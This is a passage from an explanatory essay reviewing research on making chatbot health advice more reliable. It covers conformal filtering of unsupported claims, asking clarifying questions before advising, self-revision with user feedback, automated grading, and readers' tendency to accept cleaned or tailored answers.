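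*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives results for Llama at two targets. The published success rates count empty answers as successes. The table separates empty answers from other successes, using figures calculated from the two papers' results. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches.

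| Per 100 questions | Answer with no unsupported claims | Answer with an unsupported claim | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama on HotpotQA, unfiltered | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Llama on HotpotQA, 90% target | 51 | 10 | 39 |
| Llama on HotpotQA, 95% target | 17 | 4 | 79 |
| GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, unfiltered | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, 95% target | 15 | 2 | 83 |

At the 90% target, filtering leaves 28 fewer answers with an unsupported claim and 11 fewer without one, which looks like a reasonable trade for someone who would be harmed by an error. Raising the target to 95% removes another six answers with an unsupported claim, but also 34 without one. On Natural Questions, about 98% of GPT-6 Luna's filtered answers officially counted as successes, but 83 of those 98 successes were blank.

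These figures may exaggerate the loss. Each test had only 30 calibration questions, so at a 95% target k was 30 (31 × 0.95, rounded up) and the working threshold was the largest value on the list. One confident error in the calibration set could therefore cause heavy deletion everywhere. But in Rehman and Yeh's tests each model family checked its own claims, and may have counted some errors as supported.

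Better scores would also reduce the loss, because a filter deletes good claims when it can't tell them from bad ones. Noh and colleagues kept more true claims by combining scores from several LLMs. Chen and colleagues tested small models trained to check whether a document supports a claim. These models scored claims as well as LLMs or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### Why deletion can't repair an omission

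A filter can only remove text from an answer. The burn answer doesn't warn against bursting the blister, and a filter can't add that warning at any threshold.

Deleting poor advice can also leave out something the user needs. If the working threshold were 75, the burn answer would keep only the advice about running water and rings. Both pieces of advice are sound, so the filter would have succeeded by its own standard. But it would also have removed the only mention of a doctor, leaving nothing to suggest that a blistered hand might need medical attention.

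Deleting poor advice would not fix most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in health advice, because those errors were omissions. To repair an omission, a system has to identify what a good answer should contain, which often depends on facts about the user that the chatbot doesn't have.

### Asking before answering

A chatbot can ask for those facts before it gives advice. Many first messages in the Oxford trial were incomplete, and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that safety tests should begin with messages like these, because taking a patient's history is a large part of diagnosis. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors already had the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

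The paper's main example is a person who is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. GPT-5.5 gave advice about fluids and bland food, then listed warning signs, and asked about existing medical conditions only at the end. The person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which makes vomiting a possible emergency. Someone too ill to read to the end might never have mentioned the diabetes or the missed injection.

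*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tests a simple instruction to ask the most important questions first. Three models each responded to four scripted cases, with and without the instruction. The first reply gave home-care advice in 9 of 12 conversations without the instruction and in none with it.

Instructing the models to ask questions first did not ensure that they asked the right one. In further tests of the vomiting case, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the models had the medical knowledge but didn't ask for the fact they needed to apply it. The tests show that this failure can happen, but with so few conversations and no real patients, they can't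 show how often it does.

Real users seem to like being asked questions before they get an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's "Wayfinding AI", which asks about the user's situation. In an early study, 10 people discussed their own symptoms with two versions, one that answered immediately and one that first asked questions for at least four turns. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first.

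Where the questions appeared also mattered. In a second study, the chatbot put its questions at varying places in long answers, and only one of 10 people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. The researchers later moved the answer to a separate column so that only the questions appeared in the conversation.

In the final study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both the Wayfinding AI and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which to use next time.

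The study did not check whether the advice was right, and the researchers had told participants not to act on it. The two chatbots also had different layouts, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. In the Fitbit trial by Breda and colleagues, drawing out more information produced better lists of possible diagnoses, which is better evidence about accuracy. Neither study shows whether people made better decisions afterwards.

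### Checking and correcting the draft

A model can also look for mistakes in a draft and rewrite it. Unlike a filter, a rewrite can add missing advice. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took an LLM's answers to 500 hard questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic, and planted one error at a time. Sometimes they swapped a name or reversed cause and effect. Other times they removed an essential detail, so that, for example, a command to delete inactive accounts would delete every account.

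They then asked a large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user's comment about the error.

| Share of errors fixed | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% |
| Large model, real chats | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real chats | 26% | 53% |

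The large model fixed most of the planted errors without help, which suggests a second pass is worth trying. However, all of those drafts contained an error, so the results don't show how often a second pass would spoil a good answer. Another LLM judged whether each problem was fixed. The figures for real chats are less reliable because its judgments there agreed with a human check only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

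User corrections help most with errors that a model can't find alone, but users often don't notice these errors. For example, a user who believes the advice about ice won't tell the chatbot that it is wrong. Corrections from earlier users could still help later users if developers used them to improve the model.

Automated graders are worse at choosing between answers than these repair rates suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. For planted errors, it chose the corrected answer in 81% of the small model's cases but only 55% of the large model's. For real chats, the figures were 54% and 34%. Guessing would not necessarily score 50%, because the grader could also declare a tie. Still, a system that used this grader to choose its final answer would often have discarded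 the correction.

The large model was also worse at judging corrections to errors it couldn't fix without feedback. When it compared the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected one 72% of the time on questions where it had needed feedback to fix the error, compared with 88% where it hadn't. A second opinion from a similar model is therefore least useful for errors that the first model can't fix by itself.

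Grading is easier when a correct answer is available for comparison. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems to patients' questions about their time in hospital. Three medical students rated each answer. The researchers also ranked the systems automatically by how closely their answers resembled answers written by clinicians. The best automated ranking had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.56 with the students' ranking of the systems on whether their answers addressed the question. This means the two rankings put a pair of systems in the same order about 78% of the time, ignoring ties.

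That is useful to a developer deciding which system to release, but less useful to a chatbot checking its own draft. A live chatbot has no clinician's answer to compare its draft with, and such measures are less reliable for single answers than for whole systems. When the researchers used sentences from the patient's medical notes instead of a clinician's answer, some measures tended to rank the better systems lower. Even the three students' ratings on this point matched for only 40% of the answers.

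### Would people trust a cleaner answer too much?

Removing most of the errors from an answer could make people less likely to notice the rest, because readers are more careful when they see obvious mistakes. A filter that deleted the advice about water from the burn answer but kept the advice about ice would also remove the contradiction between them, making the answer more dangerous.

No published trial seems to have shown people the same answers with and without deletions and recorded what they did. The closest evidence concerns clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Each person received three answers, each with three paragraphs of recommendations. One answer was sound. The other two were partly correct, with one paragraph that broke a stated requirement, for example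 by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one. People could find the error by comparing the answer with the task.

Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. The answers they received followed those preferences but contained just as many errors.

| Condition | Sound answers accepted unchanged | Flawed answers accepted unchanged | Discrimination |
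|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifying questions | 61% | 39% | 0.22 |
| Two clarifying questions | 76% | 52% | 0.24 |

The questions made people accept more answers, both sound and flawed, and barely changed how well they told the two apart. People spent 55 seconds reading an answer instead of 81 and felt less need to double-check it, although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They were also more likely to keep a faulty paragraph if the assistant had asked about that part of the task (72%) than if it hadn't (59%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed their choice.

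Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers suited people's preferences better. Real clarifying questions can also prevent errors, but this experiment did not allow them to. At these rates, people would accept fewer flawed answers overall if the questions reduced the share of answers with errors by more than a quarter (1 − 39/52).

Deletion might instead make an answer less convincing, since Steyvers and colleagues found that readers were more confident in longer explanations. With Llama at the 90% target, though, the filter cut the number of answers with an unsupported claim from 38 to 10 per 100 questions. Even if readers accepted all 10, they would be misled less often than readers who accepted more than about 27% of the original 38.

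That comparison covers only unsupported claims. It leaves out the 39 questions that got no answer and any essential advice the filter deleted from the other answers. A trial would have to record whether people noticed that something was missing, and whether those who got no answer asked a pharmacist, searched the web or went without advice.
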